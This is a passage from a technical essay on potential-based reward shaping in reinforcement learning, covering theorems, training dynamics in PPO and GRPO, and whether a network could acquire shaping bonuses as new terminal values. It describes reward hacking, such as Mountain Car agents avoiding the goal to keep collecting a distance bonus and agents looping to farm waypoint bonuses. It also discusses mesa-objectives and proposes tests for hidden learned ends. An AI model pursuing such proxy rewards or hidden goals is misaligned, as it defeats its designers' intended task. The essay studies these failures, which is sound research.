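Comparing fragments of trajectories is the strictest test of the guarantee. Under the original reward, one-step clips of the agent entering W and staying at S are both worth 0. Shaping with Φ(W) = 3 raises the first to 2.7, because the clip ends before the 3 is subtracted. Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of fragments, given unlimited data, determine the reward of every possible step. Someone who judges short clips therefore treats a potential as a real reward, for the same reason that a short-sighted planner does.

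The last column has its "preserved" only because the environment is fixed. A designer who knows the transition probabilities has several extra freedoms:

- The reward for an impossible step can be anything. Paying 50 for going straight from L to G changes nothing as long as there is no such door.
- When a step has several possible outcomes, the designer can shift reward between them if the average stays the same.
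- The best actions only have to stay ahead of the others, by any margin.

Ng and colleagues allowed for such cases in their abstract, where they claimed necessity only when no further assumptions are made about the environment.

Each of these freedoms is risky if the environment later changes. If someone opens a door from L to G, the best policy from S goes through it for a return of 0.9 × 50 = 45. Similarly, if a step leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1,000 for the first room and −1,000 for the second averages to zero, but if the odds shift to 60–40 in favor of the first room, the average becomes 200. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that two rewards can have the same expected value for every action in one environment, while in a second environment one of them can have any expected value for the actions whose outcomes differ. Potential-based terms avoid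 this problem because their proof doesn't use the transition probabilities. This is a good reason to test for added ends with the 1999 criterion rather than by checking whether the best policy happens to stay the same in one building.

### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues explain the form of the shaping term by an analogy with physics. A hiker's total gain in height depends only on where the walk starts and finishes, because the slope at each point is the gradient of a single quantity, height. They treat states as points and possible steps as arrows between them, and define the gradient of Φ along an arrow as γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), which is the shaping term. The return corresponds to the hiker's total gain in height.

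In a whirlpool, by contrast, a boat can gain speed each time it goes round. Physicists call the measure of this rotation curl. The version for rewards compares routes as in the last section, but only routes of two steps each. For S–W–S and S–L–S, a state bonus of 3 at W gives a curl of 3, and a potential of 3 at W gives a curl of 0.

Curl is easier to check than whole runs, but zero curl proves that a reward is potential-based only under an extra condition. Whenever two different steps lead out of a state, the agent must be able to follow each with a step to some common state. The building doesn't meet this condition at W, since no place is one step away from both S and G. There is no other two-step route to compare with S–W–G, so the reward of 10 for finishing, the only reward that defines the task, has zero curl and would pass the test.

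### Picking one reward from each family

Rewards that differ only by a potential-based term form a family. The remainder from the last section, which Jenner and colleagues get by removing the potential-based part of a reward, is the family's standard member. Its divergence is zero, which means that, after each reward is multiplied by a weight chosen in advance, the rewards on the steps out of each state add up to γ times the sum of the rewards on the steps into it. It also has the lowest weighted sum of squared rewards in the family.

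The table shows this for the building, first with equal weights and then with a weight of one hundredth on the finishing step. The potential at G stays at 0 because the run ends there.

| Step | Original reward | Smallest reward, equal weights | Smallest reward, low weight on finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, stay | 0 | −0.92 | −0.14 |
| S to W | 0 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| S to L | 0 | −1.01 | −0.16 |
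| W to G | 10 | 0.55 | 8.54 |
| W to S | 0 | −1.17 | −0.18 |
| L, stay | 0 | −0.91 | −0.14 |
| L to S | 0 | −0.82 | −0.13 |

A designer's potential-based hints have no effect on this standard member, but it depends strongly on the chosen weights, so it isn't a reliable account of the agent's terminal values. In the table's equal-weights column, the agent seems to dislike almost every step it could take and to care only mildly about finishing, while in the next column it seems to care a lot about finishing. Adding a door that no good policy would use can also change the numbers.

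Jenner and colleagues compare their choice to gauge fixing in physics, which means picking one convenient description out of many equivalent ones. Sea level, for example, is a convenient zero for measuring height, but the differences in height between mountains would be the same from any other zero. The counterpart here is the difference in return between two complete runs from the same start. In all three columns, finishing from S by the shortest route is worth 9 more than staying at S forever. These differences belong to the family as a whole, and they are the best candidate in this mathematics for terminal value.

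Even that holds only for an agent that looks ahead over the whole run and uses the right discount factor. An agent at S that looks one step ahead has no preference among its three actions under the original reward, but it goes to W under the smallest reward with equal weights. So two rewards in the same family can amount to different goals for a limited agent.

### Potentials that change during training

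The potential in the 1999 theorem is fixed, but a designer may want to revise it as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change while the agent learns. The term becomes

γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(current state, time of arrival here)

The sum still telescopes as long as the agent, when it leaves a state, loses the potential that state had when the agent arrived. If the potential at W rises from 3 to 5 while the agent is there, the agent should still lose 3 when it leaves. A program that subtracts the new value, 5, adds a penalty of 2 for visiting W.

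In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to extend this result with a method for turning any extra reward into a potential-based one, so that a person could give advice in whatever form came naturally. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the method can change the best policy.

The method looks for a potential whose differences reproduce the advice. If the advice is a reward A(s, a), it needs a potential for each pair of state and action such that

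γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a)

on average. Rearranged, this is the equation for the value of a policy whose reward is −A. The program can therefore learn Φ in the same way as it learns any value function, starting from 0 and updating it alongside the agent.

When the potential depends on the action, the shaped value of an action is its original value minus Φ(s, a), so the subtraction no longer affects all the actions in a state equally. To find the best action, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing. The 2015 argument was that the agent only had to add back the initial potential, which was 0, so no correction was necessary. Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake by writing out the sum from an arbitrary time t. The sum leaves −Φ at time t, so the agent has to add back the current potential, and the initial potential is the right correction only for the first step.

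The method's aim was also a warning sign. Once Φ has settled, the agent receives, on average, exactly the advice the person gave. If that advice is a bonus of 3 for entering state W, the agent again walks between S and W forever. Writing the bonus as a difference of potentials doesn't prevent this if the agent never adds back what the potential took away.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that gave 1 for each move away from it. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent with the 2015 method didn't settle on the best policy, even when they made it explore more. It did once they added the correct term back. The original tests couldn't have revealed the fault because they used only helpful advice, which favours the same policy as the true reward.

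With good advice on the same small grid, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues suggest that the potential keeps falling during training, so the amount the agent adds back is more negative than the amount the reward included earlier, which discourages the moves that the advice recommends. They propose leaving the reward alone and letting the advice influence only the choice of action, with a weight that falls to zero over time. On the small grid, this method found the best policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it sped up learning on that grid, on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. As Forbes and colleagues note, the method preserves the best policy by removing the advice for part of the training.

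### Potentials that depend on the past

Many extra rewards depend on more than the current step. Intrinsic motivation, a common kind, rewards an agent for things like reaching unfamiliar states or encountering events it failed to predict, so the same state can earn a bonus on the first visit and none on the tenth.

Forbes and colleagues give a condition under which shaping rewards leave the best policies unchanged in runs that end, even if the potential Φ depends on everything that has happened so far. If the run ends at step N, the shaping adds γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t to the return from time t onwards. The best policies stay the same if the expected value of this quantity doesn't depend on the action at time t. Earlier methods made each term harmless separately, whereas this condition allows both terms to depend on the action, provided that the effects cancel.

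Their simplest method gives every bonus as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. Suppose the agent gets 3 for entering W and goes S–W–S–W–G. It gets 3 on the first step and 3 on the third, then loses 3 / 0.9³ + 3 / 0.9 ≈ 7.45 on the fourth and last. The discounted total is 3 + 0.81 × 3 − 0.729 × 7.45 = 0, so the detour gains nothing. This works only if the run is sure to end. In the building without a time limit, an agent that walks between S and W forever never loses its bonuses and keeps the full 15.8.

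The method also requires that a bonus doesn't depend on later actions, which rules out rewards for keeping options open. A more general version lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus, as long as this happens exactly once and never before the agent has received it. In two small simulated tasks, these methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy, and some also sped up learning.

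Forbes and colleagues count the long delay before the bonuses are cancelled out as an advantage, since the agent takes a long time to learn that they are worthless in the end and uses them as hints in the meantime. The implications for the agent's ends are mixed, because the best policy ignores the bonuses but the method relies on the agent pursuing them for much of its training as if they were worth having.

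### Potentials over what the agent knows

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) points out another oddity in taking back an exploration bonus at the end of a run. What an agent learned in one run is still useful in the next, so the value of that knowledge shouldn't drop to zero when the run ends. The paper treats learning itself as a decision problem, in which a state consists of the agent's position and everything it has observed so far. A potential can then assign a number to what the agent knows as well as to where it is.

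In this larger problem, a policy is a complete learning method, and the best one gets the highest expected return while the agent is still finding out which environment it is in. Lidayan and colleagues proved that both halves of the 1999 theorem carry over. Potential-based terms over these larger states never change which learning methods are best, and any other extra reward changes which are best in some case. The proof is harder than the original because the agent observes rewards, so they are part of the state.

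They also split the value of such a state in two. The value of information is how much more reward the agent can expect to earn because of what it has learned, and the value of opportunity is what its position would be worth if it had learned nothing. This split shows how curiosity can be a means to earning reward. A television that flips randomly between channels is endlessly surprising, but watching it has no value of information if nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more reward. An agent that gets a plain bonus for surprise may watch it anyway.

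A second theorem covers the more common case, in which the agent ends up with an ordinary policy for one environment. Here the potential at the end of a run may not be 0, so the agent can keep it as a real bonus. Lidayan and colleagues limit the bonus's effect by requiring that the potential never falls during training and stays below some ceiling. The number of different places visited so far is an example. Such a potential must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount, so the bonus runs out. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is almost as good as the best policy under the original one.

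They tested this in Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag on the hill. The car loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 200 steps. The agents learned by PPO, a widely used actor–critic method, with ten training runs for each kind of reward. When the extra reward was the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley, the agents learned to avoid the flag so they could keep collecting that reward. With a potential based on a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far, they learned to reach the flag sooner than with no extra reward. An ordinary potential based on the current distance was safe, as the 1999 theorem requires, but it didn't help the agents learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this may be because the car loses reward every time it rolls back down, which it has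 to do to build up speed.

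## Proofs about what shaping does to a network during training

The theorems so far compare finished policies. During training, each batch of experience changes a network's weights slightly, and two networks can end up different even if their tasks have the same best policy. Whether a potential has a lasting effect on a network depends on how it affects those weight changes.

### Shaping as a starting belief

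The cleanest result concerns a learner with a table in place of a network. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step it computes the error

r + γ × (highest estimate at the next state) − Q(s, a)

and adds a fixed fraction of the error to Q(s, a). Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners of this kind. One receives the potential-based term. The other receives only the original reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to the estimate for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same changes to their tables.

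In the four-place building, let Φ(W) = 3 and let each update add half the error. The shaped learner's table starts at 0. The unshaped learner's table starts at 3 for both actions at W and at 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Error for the shaped learner | Error for the unshaped learner | Change in both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to W | 2.7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.7 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | +1.35 |
| W to G | (10 − 3) + 0 − 0 = 7 | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 | +3.5 |

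The proof is by induction. Suppose both tables have changed by the same amounts so far, so the unshaped learner's estimates are still higher by Φ. Its error then contains the extra terms γΦ(next state) and −Φ(current state), which sum to the shaping term that the other learner receives. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at the next update.

The learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for an occasional random action, and the softmax rule, the noisy policy from the last section. The learners would behave differently under a rule that picked actions in proportion to their estimates. After the two steps above, the estimates at W are 3.5 and 0 for the shaped learner and 6.5 and 3 for the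 unshaped one, so the shaped learner would always finish and the unshaped one would finish 68% of the time. Wiewiora's result extends to related table-based methods, but he left open whether it holds for continuous states.

For a table-based learner, a potential acts as an initial estimate of each state's value. Experience then overwrites that estimate, as it should for derived value. The unshaped learner's estimate of 3 for finishing from W rises to 10, and if someone walls up the door to G, its estimates at W fall towards 0. No set of starting values can imitate a state bonus, because the learner keeps receiving the bonus and its table settles on different values than it would without it.

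Initial value estimates can still help or hurt learning a great deal. Wiewiora cites earlier results on how long a learner takes to find a goal for the first time. That time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the estimates start too low, but in a deterministic environment it grows only polynomially if they start too high.

Even with a perfect potential, how fast an agent learns depends on its starting value estimates, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With Φ = V*, as in the building, right moves earn 0 and wrong moves earn less. If all estimates start at −1, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it is wrong. If they start at 1, the agent has to try every action. Neither learner settled within 100,000 steps, while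 one that started at 0 learned fast. Müller and Kudenko also note that if the potential changes during training, no choice of starting values reproduces the learning, so the equivalence between shaping and starting values no longer holds.

### The average update to a policy

Many methods adjust a policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs the policy, adds up the return G from each step t onwards, and changes the weights by an amount proportional to

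G × ∇log π(a | s)

where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which changing the weights most quickly raises the log-probability of the action taken. A higher return pushes harder in that direction.

If the final potential is 0, shaping replaces G by G − Φ(s). To find the average effect of the extra part, weight each action's push by its probability:

−Φ(s) × Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = −Φ(s) × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = −Φ(s) × ∇1 = 0

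The middle step uses π∇log π = ∇π, and the last step uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. A quantity subtracted from the return in this way is called a baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues proved in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) that any function of the earlier states and actions can serve as a baseline without changing the average update.

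Suppose a policy with a single weight finishes from W half the time and turns back half the time. Finishing gives a return of 10, and turning back gives 8.1 if the agent then goes straight to the goal. The direction for this weight is +0.5 when the agent finishes and −0.5 when it turns back, so increasing the weight makes finishing more likely.

| Potential at W | Push when the agent finishes | Push when it turns back | Average push |
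|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | −4.05 | +0.475 |
| 3 | +3.5 | −2.55 | +0.475 |
| 9 | +0.5 | +0.45 | +0.475 |
| −100 | +55 | −54.05 | +0.475 |

The average is the same with or without shaping at every setting of the weights. So if two networks start with equal weights and follow the exact average, one with shaping and one without, their weights stay equal throughout training. This result is stronger than the 1999 theorem because it covers every policy the network passes through during training. It also means that any speed-up or lasting effect from shaping has to come from a departure from the exact average. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) similarly accepts that shaping doesn't affect the policy gradient in theory, and looks to function approximation and exploration to explain the practical differences.

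The same derivation works for language models, where a state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations and shows that the model's log-probability for each token equals a task reward plus V(next state) − V(current state). Using these log-probabilities as rewards therefore lowers the return from each token onward by V(current state), but the average REINFORCE update is the same as with the task reward alone.

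### What a critic cancels

A critic can remove the potential from each individual update as well as from the average. Suppose the critic in the unshaped run estimates V̂, and the critic in the shaped run has learned V̂ − Φ. The shaped temporal-difference error is

δ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V̂(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V̂(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

which is the unshaped error. If V̂ is 4 at S and 6 at W, the move from S to W gives 0 + 5.4 − 4 = 1.4 without shaping. With Φ(W) = 3 it gives 2.7 + 0.9 × 3 − 4, which is also 1.4.

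*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) sets out this identity and its conditions. The final potential must be 0, the program must add the critic's estimate when a time limit cuts a run short, and it must not rescale the rewards. A designer could build in the match from the start by subtracting Φ from the critic's output, but the shaped run would then repeat the unshaped one exactly, making the shaping pointless.

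### Shaping inside ordinary training

Most actor–critic systems already shape their rewards, whether or not the designer adds a potential. Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, estimates the advantage of an action at step t as

δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0, the estimate is a single δ, which varies little from sample to sample but inherits the critic's mistakes. With λ = 1, the sum telescopes to the actual return minus V̂(s_t), which is right on average with any critic but noisy. Designers usually choose something in between, and PPO commonly uses this estimate.

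Each δ is the original reward plus a potential-based term with Φ = V̂. Schulman and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as the return of a shaped reward under the lower discount factor γλ. This leaves a state bonus of γ(1 − λ)V̂(s′), by the formula for mismatched discount factors in the last section. With Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the bonus is about 5% of the critic's value for each state entered.

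With an accurate critic, this bonus adds no new terminal value, because it restores exactly what the steeper discounting removes. In the building, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.45. An agent going from S to the goal gets a bonus of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for entering W, and then 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for finishing, a total of 9. If the critic wrongly values W at 20, the total is 13.5, and training favours W too much until the critic improves. The state bonus here expresses derived value, because it is computed from the critic's estimates, which are learned from the reward.

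Without that correction, the same arithmetic produces a lasting bonus. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to score a language agent's progress and takes the score as the potential. It discounts the shaped rewards by an extra factor ρ to make credit depend on when the agent makes progress, so a potential k steps ahead stays in the return with weight γᵏ(1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. But the method has no critic, and the scores don't change when the reward does, so the agent earns more for spending time in high-scoring states whether or not they lead to success.

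### Where a trace can remain

The exact results assume expected updates, a critic that has already adjusted to the shaped reward, or a tabular learner. A potential can affect a network when training departs from these conditions in any of six ways.

A critic starts training without having learned −Φ. Until it does, the designer's potential adds the following to the estimated advantage:

−Φ(s_t) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s_(t+1)) + γλΦ(s_(t+2)) + …]

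The part before the bracket is a baseline. The rest is a state bonus, so early training rewards the agent for reaching states with a high potential. If all the potentials are negative, the bonus becomes a penalty for staying in the run, and the agent can escape it by ending the run in any way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate this effect for a grid with a deadly strip of lava. Halfway to the goal, with a potential that rises from −1 at the start to 0, the best step forward receives about 0.12 and a step into the lava receives 0.5. The shaping adds the same total over a whole run whether the agent reaches the goal or dies in the lava, but their agents died more often early in training.

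Sampling noise matters because a network learns from the individual pushes in the earlier table, not from their exact average. With a potential of −100, turning back from W once pushes the policy strongly towards turning back again. In general, a low baseline makes whatever the agent has just done more likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*. They studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using natural policy gradient, which here divides each push by the probability of the action taken. They proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the policy can choose the worse action forever. With a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, depending on the size of the updates. Variance doesn't explain this, since some pairs of baselines had equal variance but different outcomes.

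*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1 if the baseline is the state's true value, V, and the step size is suitable. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive. A shaped run has the same baseline once its critic has learned V − Φ, because the critic and the potential Φ together subtract exactly V.

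Training programs also cut experience into pieces, and a cut after N steps leaves the remainder γᴺΦ(s_N) from the last section. If the program adds the critic's discounted estimate at the cut, γᴺ[V̂(s_N) − Φ(s_N)], the remainder cancels. If it treats the cut as a real ending and adds nothing, it must set the potential there to 0, as before. If it both sets the potential to 0 and adds the critic's estimate, it leaves −γᴺΦ(s_N), the same error with the opposite sign.

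In many systems, the policy and critic share their early layers. The critic has to fit V − Φ, so its errors train those layers to represent Φ. In the building, a potential of 3 at W would train them to distinguish W from other places even if the policy's own updates did not. The policy then works from different internal features than it would without shaping, but whether this affects what the network pursues is a separate question.

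Clipping and normalisation make an update depend on more than the average. PPO reuses each batch several times and stops changing an action's probability once it has moved far enough. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain that this stopping point is above the old probability when the advantage is positive and below it when the advantage is negative. Without a critic, turning back at W scores 8.1 with no shaping and −0.9 with a potential of 9, so clipping limits how far its probability rises in the first case and how far it falls in the second. They also note that PPO can give different results for two reward models that agree on every comparison between answers and differ only by a constant. Rescaling adds a further mismatch if the scale changes during a run. If the program divides the reward by 1 when the agent enters W and by 2 when it leaves,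 the agent gains 2.7 and loses only 1.5.

Shaping changes the function a Q-network has to learn. Unlike in a table, updating a network's estimate for one state also shifts its estimates for others. Wiewiora's proof still holds if the unshaped learner's output is a network plus a fixed Φ(s), because both networks then receive the same errors and make the same changes. But a plain unshaped network has to fit Q*, while a shaped one has to fit Q* − Φ, which may be simpler or more jagged. If the network can't fit its target well, its errors can differ between actions and change which one has the highest estimate. Designers also have less control over a network's starting estimates than over a table's. To compensate, Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, though this distorts the reward for the step that ends the run.

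| Channel | Stops acting when | Can keep acting when |
|---|---|---|
| Critic that has not learned −Φ | the critic fits V − Φ | the critic can't observe what Φ depends on |
| Sampling noise | batches are very large, or an accurate critic supplies the baseline | batches are small and there is no good critic |
| Truncated runs | the program handles the cut consistently | the program leaves a potential at a cut it treats as final |
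| Shared layers | training of the critic stops | the critic still has to represent −Φ |
| Clipping and normalisation | advantages no longer contain Φ and the reward scale is steady | the reward scale keeps changing with Φ |
| Q-network fitting a different function | the network fits Q* − Φ closely | the network is too limited to fit it |

A critic's limited view is a practical concern. Khabibullaev and Dandekar let their agent see only a few squares around it, but the potential depended on its position on the whole map. The agent never learned in some of the shaped runs. They name the critic's difficulty with this limited view as one possible cause, but didn't test this.

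After a channel stops acting, its earlier effects remain until new experience undoes them, and the policy determines what experience the network gets. Suppose Φ(L) = 100, and the agent learns to go to L and stay there before the critic has caught up. The critic then learns that L has a shaped value of −100. Another step in L now gives δ = −10 − 90 + 100 = 0. Leaving gives −100 + 0.9 × 0 + 100 = 0, because the critic assigns S a value of 0 if the agent always returns to L. Since neither action has an advantage, training doesn't push the policy toward either one. The potential no longer rewards the agent for being in L, but the agent stays there unless it happens to explore as far as the goal.

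Chung and colleagues identify this feedback between policy and data as a main reason runs get stuck. They prove that, in their simple choice problems, sampling every action often enough guarantees convergence to the best policy. An ordinary Q-learning table has a similar guarantee if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A network that explores less and less as it trains lacks this guarantee, so an early effect of a potential may outlast all six channels.

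### Language models without a critic

Many language models are trained with group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to avoid the compute and memory a critic needs. The method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer.

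A potential-based term cancels exactly under this scheme. Language-model training usually has no discounting, so if the final potential is 0, the shaping terms in any answer add up to −Φ(prompt). The total reward of every answer in the group shifts by this same amount, and subtracting the group average removes the shift. Each sample therefore produces the same update with or without shaping, and no critic has to learn the shift first.

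*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, treats this cancellation as a problem. If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A potential-based term that ends at 0 can't change that, so *Tev* keeps the potential of the final state, and an unfinished attempt scores higher the further it got. This provides a training signal but also makes partial progress part of the objective.

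When credit is assigned to individual steps instead, and each token's credit is the sum of the shaped rewards that follow it, with no normalisation, −Φ(s) is again a baseline and cancels only on average. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step rewards in which the term doesn't cancel even on average. This version pools the rewards for all the steps of all the answers in a group, subtracts the pool's average from each, divides by the pool's standard deviation, and only then adds up the normalised rewards that follow each token.

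Suppose a prompt has two wrong answers, one with two steps and the other with eight. The potential is 0.5 from the prompt onwards and drops to 0 on the last step, so the last step of each answer has a reward of −0.5 and every other step has 0. Both answers total −0.5, so whole-answer scoring would treat them alike. But the ten step rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so normalisation turns each 0 into +0.5 and each −0.5 into −2. Summing the normalised rewards gives the first step an advantage of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in the short answer and 7 × 0.5 − 2 = +1.5 in the long one. Training therefore makes the longer wrong answer more likely, although neither the task nor the potential favours it.

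Making the potential smaller doesn't change the advantages. With a potential of 0.0005, the standard deviation also shrinks a thousandfold, so the advantages are still −1.5 and +1.5. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves more generally that, in groups where every attempt fails, the weight of the shaping term drops out of the update when that term dominates the differences in score.

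In Wang's training set-up, each step receives only its own normalised reward and not the later ones that would cancel it, so the update is as short-sighted as the agent that looks one step ahead. The 1999 theorem didn't apply anyway, because the potential measured how well the model predicted its next observation and so depended on the policy. Almost every run that kept this reward collapsed. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of training without the reward.

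Judging a step by its own change in potential is sound if the potential is accurate. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) test such a reward in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They cut an answer into six segments, estimate the chance of success at each cut by sampling continuations, and credit each segment with the change in that estimate. If the estimates are right, this change is the segment's advantage, just as a shaped reward with Φ = V* was the advantage in the building. But a wrong estimate can give a segment undeserved credit, which later rewards in the answer don't cancel.

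Other normalisation schemes fix some of these faults. *A²TGPO* (2026) shows that pooling rewards across an agent's turns favours some positions over others, and removes this bias by comparing only rewards from the same turn. But this gives each turn its own scale, so with a potential-based term, what the agent gains on reaching a state may not match what it loses on leaving. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model for how much its answer improves after it uses a tool, and writes that reward as a difference of potentials. It claims no guarantee for the full training method, partly because of the group normalisation.

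## Arguments about what it would mean for a network to absorb a shaping term

Even where a potential leaves a trace in a trained network, the trace need not be a new end. Take the four-place building with a potential of 3 at the waypoint W, so that training pays 2.7 when the agent enters W and charges 3 when it leaves. Suppose also that the trained network has goals that a reward function could describe. (It might have only habits.) There are then three possibilities:

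- The goal-only network has taken up nothing from the shaping term. It values finishing at 10, and W only as the way there.
- The full-difference network has taken up both the payment and the charge. It values finishing at 10, gains 2.7 on entering W and loses 3 on leaving.
- The waypoint-seeking network has taken up the payment without all of the charge. For this network, being in W is good in itself.

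The full-difference network behaves exactly like the goal-only network. By the 1999 theorem, the potential doesn't change the best policy or, as Müller and Kudenko also note, the ranking of the others. This remains true if someone adds or removes doors or changes the reward for finishing. Even a network that sometimes chooses badly would make the same mistakes equally often with or without the potential. These results hold as long as the discount factor, the horizon and the way runs end stay the same, and the agent can't choose where to start.

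The waypoint-seeking network has acquired a new terminal value from a policy-invariant training signal. If it learned the 2.7 bonus for reaching W but not the penalty for leaving it, it would value walking between S and W forever at 14.2 and finishing at 11.7, so it would prefer to keep walking. Training would work against this, because the shaped reward totals 0 for endless looping and 9 for finishing.

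A weaker version could go unnoticed. If the network learned about 1.9 of the charge of 3, each visit to W would leave it with a surplus of 2.7 − 0.9 × 1.9 ≈ 1, the same as a state bonus of 1. A bonus of that size doesn't change the best policy in this building, so the network would still finish every time. (A network that learned too large a charge would come to avoid W.)

All of this follows from the theorem and some arithmetic. It isn't a finding about trained networks, and it doesn't establish how likely any of the three outcomes is.

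### Tests for a new end

One can detect a waypoint-seeking network by stopping W from leading to G, or by making G reachable without W. The first test is to wall up the door between W and G. The goal-only network would then have no preference among its actions, so this test also needs a small reward elsewhere, such as a new exit from L worth 2. The second test is to leave the door from W open and add a direct door from S to G worth 9.5. The table shows what each network would do from S, using a surplus of 1 for the waypoint-seeking network.

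| Change to the building | Goal-only network | Full-difference network | Waypoint-seeking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | finishes through W (9) | finishes through W (9) | finishes through W (10) |
| W–G door walled up, exit from L worth 2 | leaves through L (1.8) | leaves through L (1.8) | walks between S and W (5.3) |
| Direct door from S to G worth 9.5 | takes the direct door (9.5) | takes the direct door (9.5) | finishes through W (10) |

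Raising the reward behind the direct door can also show how strong the new end is. A network should switch to that door once the reward exceeds 9 plus the surplus, so a switch at 9 indicates no surplus and a switch at 10 indicates a surplus of 1.

A bad result has other possible explanations. A network that had only formed a habit of going from S to W would also head for W in both tests, so experimenters have to check that the network has noticed the changed doors and still keeps going back. A network trained without any potential might also come to value W, because every successful run in the original building passes through it. Experimenters can therefore attribute the new end to the shaping term only by comparing the shaped network with one trained without shaping.

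No test of this kind can distinguish the goal-only network from the full-difference network, because any rearrangement of the doors and rewards produces another environment that the theorem covers.

### Whether a fact remains

If behaviour can't distinguish these two networks, there may be no fact about which one a designer has trained. The preference reading implies that there is no such fact, because it holds that an agent's values consist in its preferences. It gets some support from decision theory, where von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. Adding a constant to that function doesn't change the agent's preferences. The two networks' returns from a given start differ only by a constant, so on this reading the networks have the same values and the shaping has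 added nothing to them.

This argument works best if we treat preferences between whole runs as basic and the reward function as one way of writing them down. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* cautions that several of the utility theorem's assumptions fail in reinforcement learning, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that step-by-step rewards can express every reasonable preference.

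The mechanism reading is instead about what happens inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its structure and can't be determined from its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper distinguishes a network's behavioural objective, which a perfect observer would infer from its actions, from its mesa-objective, which the network uses to choose them. The goal-only and full-difference networks have the same behavioural objective but different mesa-objectives.

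*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives an everyday example of a desire that exists in the brain but has had no effect on past actions. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but has never been, and the desire may still affect later actions.

The internal difference could affect behavior later. Suppose an agent at S learns that the run will end after its next step and is offered a reward of 1 to stay where it is. The goal-only network stays, since it has no time to reach G. The full-difference network goes to W for a reward of 2.7, because the run ends before it incurs the penalty of 3 for leaving. A change in the discount factor could have a similar effect. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a trip from S to W and back would be worth 2.7 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.2 to a network that had stored the reward and penalty as fixed amounts, but nothing to a network that had stored the potential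 of 3 and recalculated them with the new discount factor.

The two readings are fairly close. When a run ends is a fact about the world, like the position of a door. Someone who identifies values with preferences should therefore count the choices an agent would make in shortened runs, and the networks do choose differently in those runs. A changed discount factor is harder to classify, since an agent with a different discount factor may be a different agent. The readings clearly conflict only over a network whose rewards and penalties would cancel under every horizon and discount factor. The mechanism reading is weakest there, because Hubinger and colleagues care about the mesa-objective mainly as a way to predict behaviour in new situations, and knowing about these rewards and penalties would not change the predictions.

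### Whether reward should express the goal

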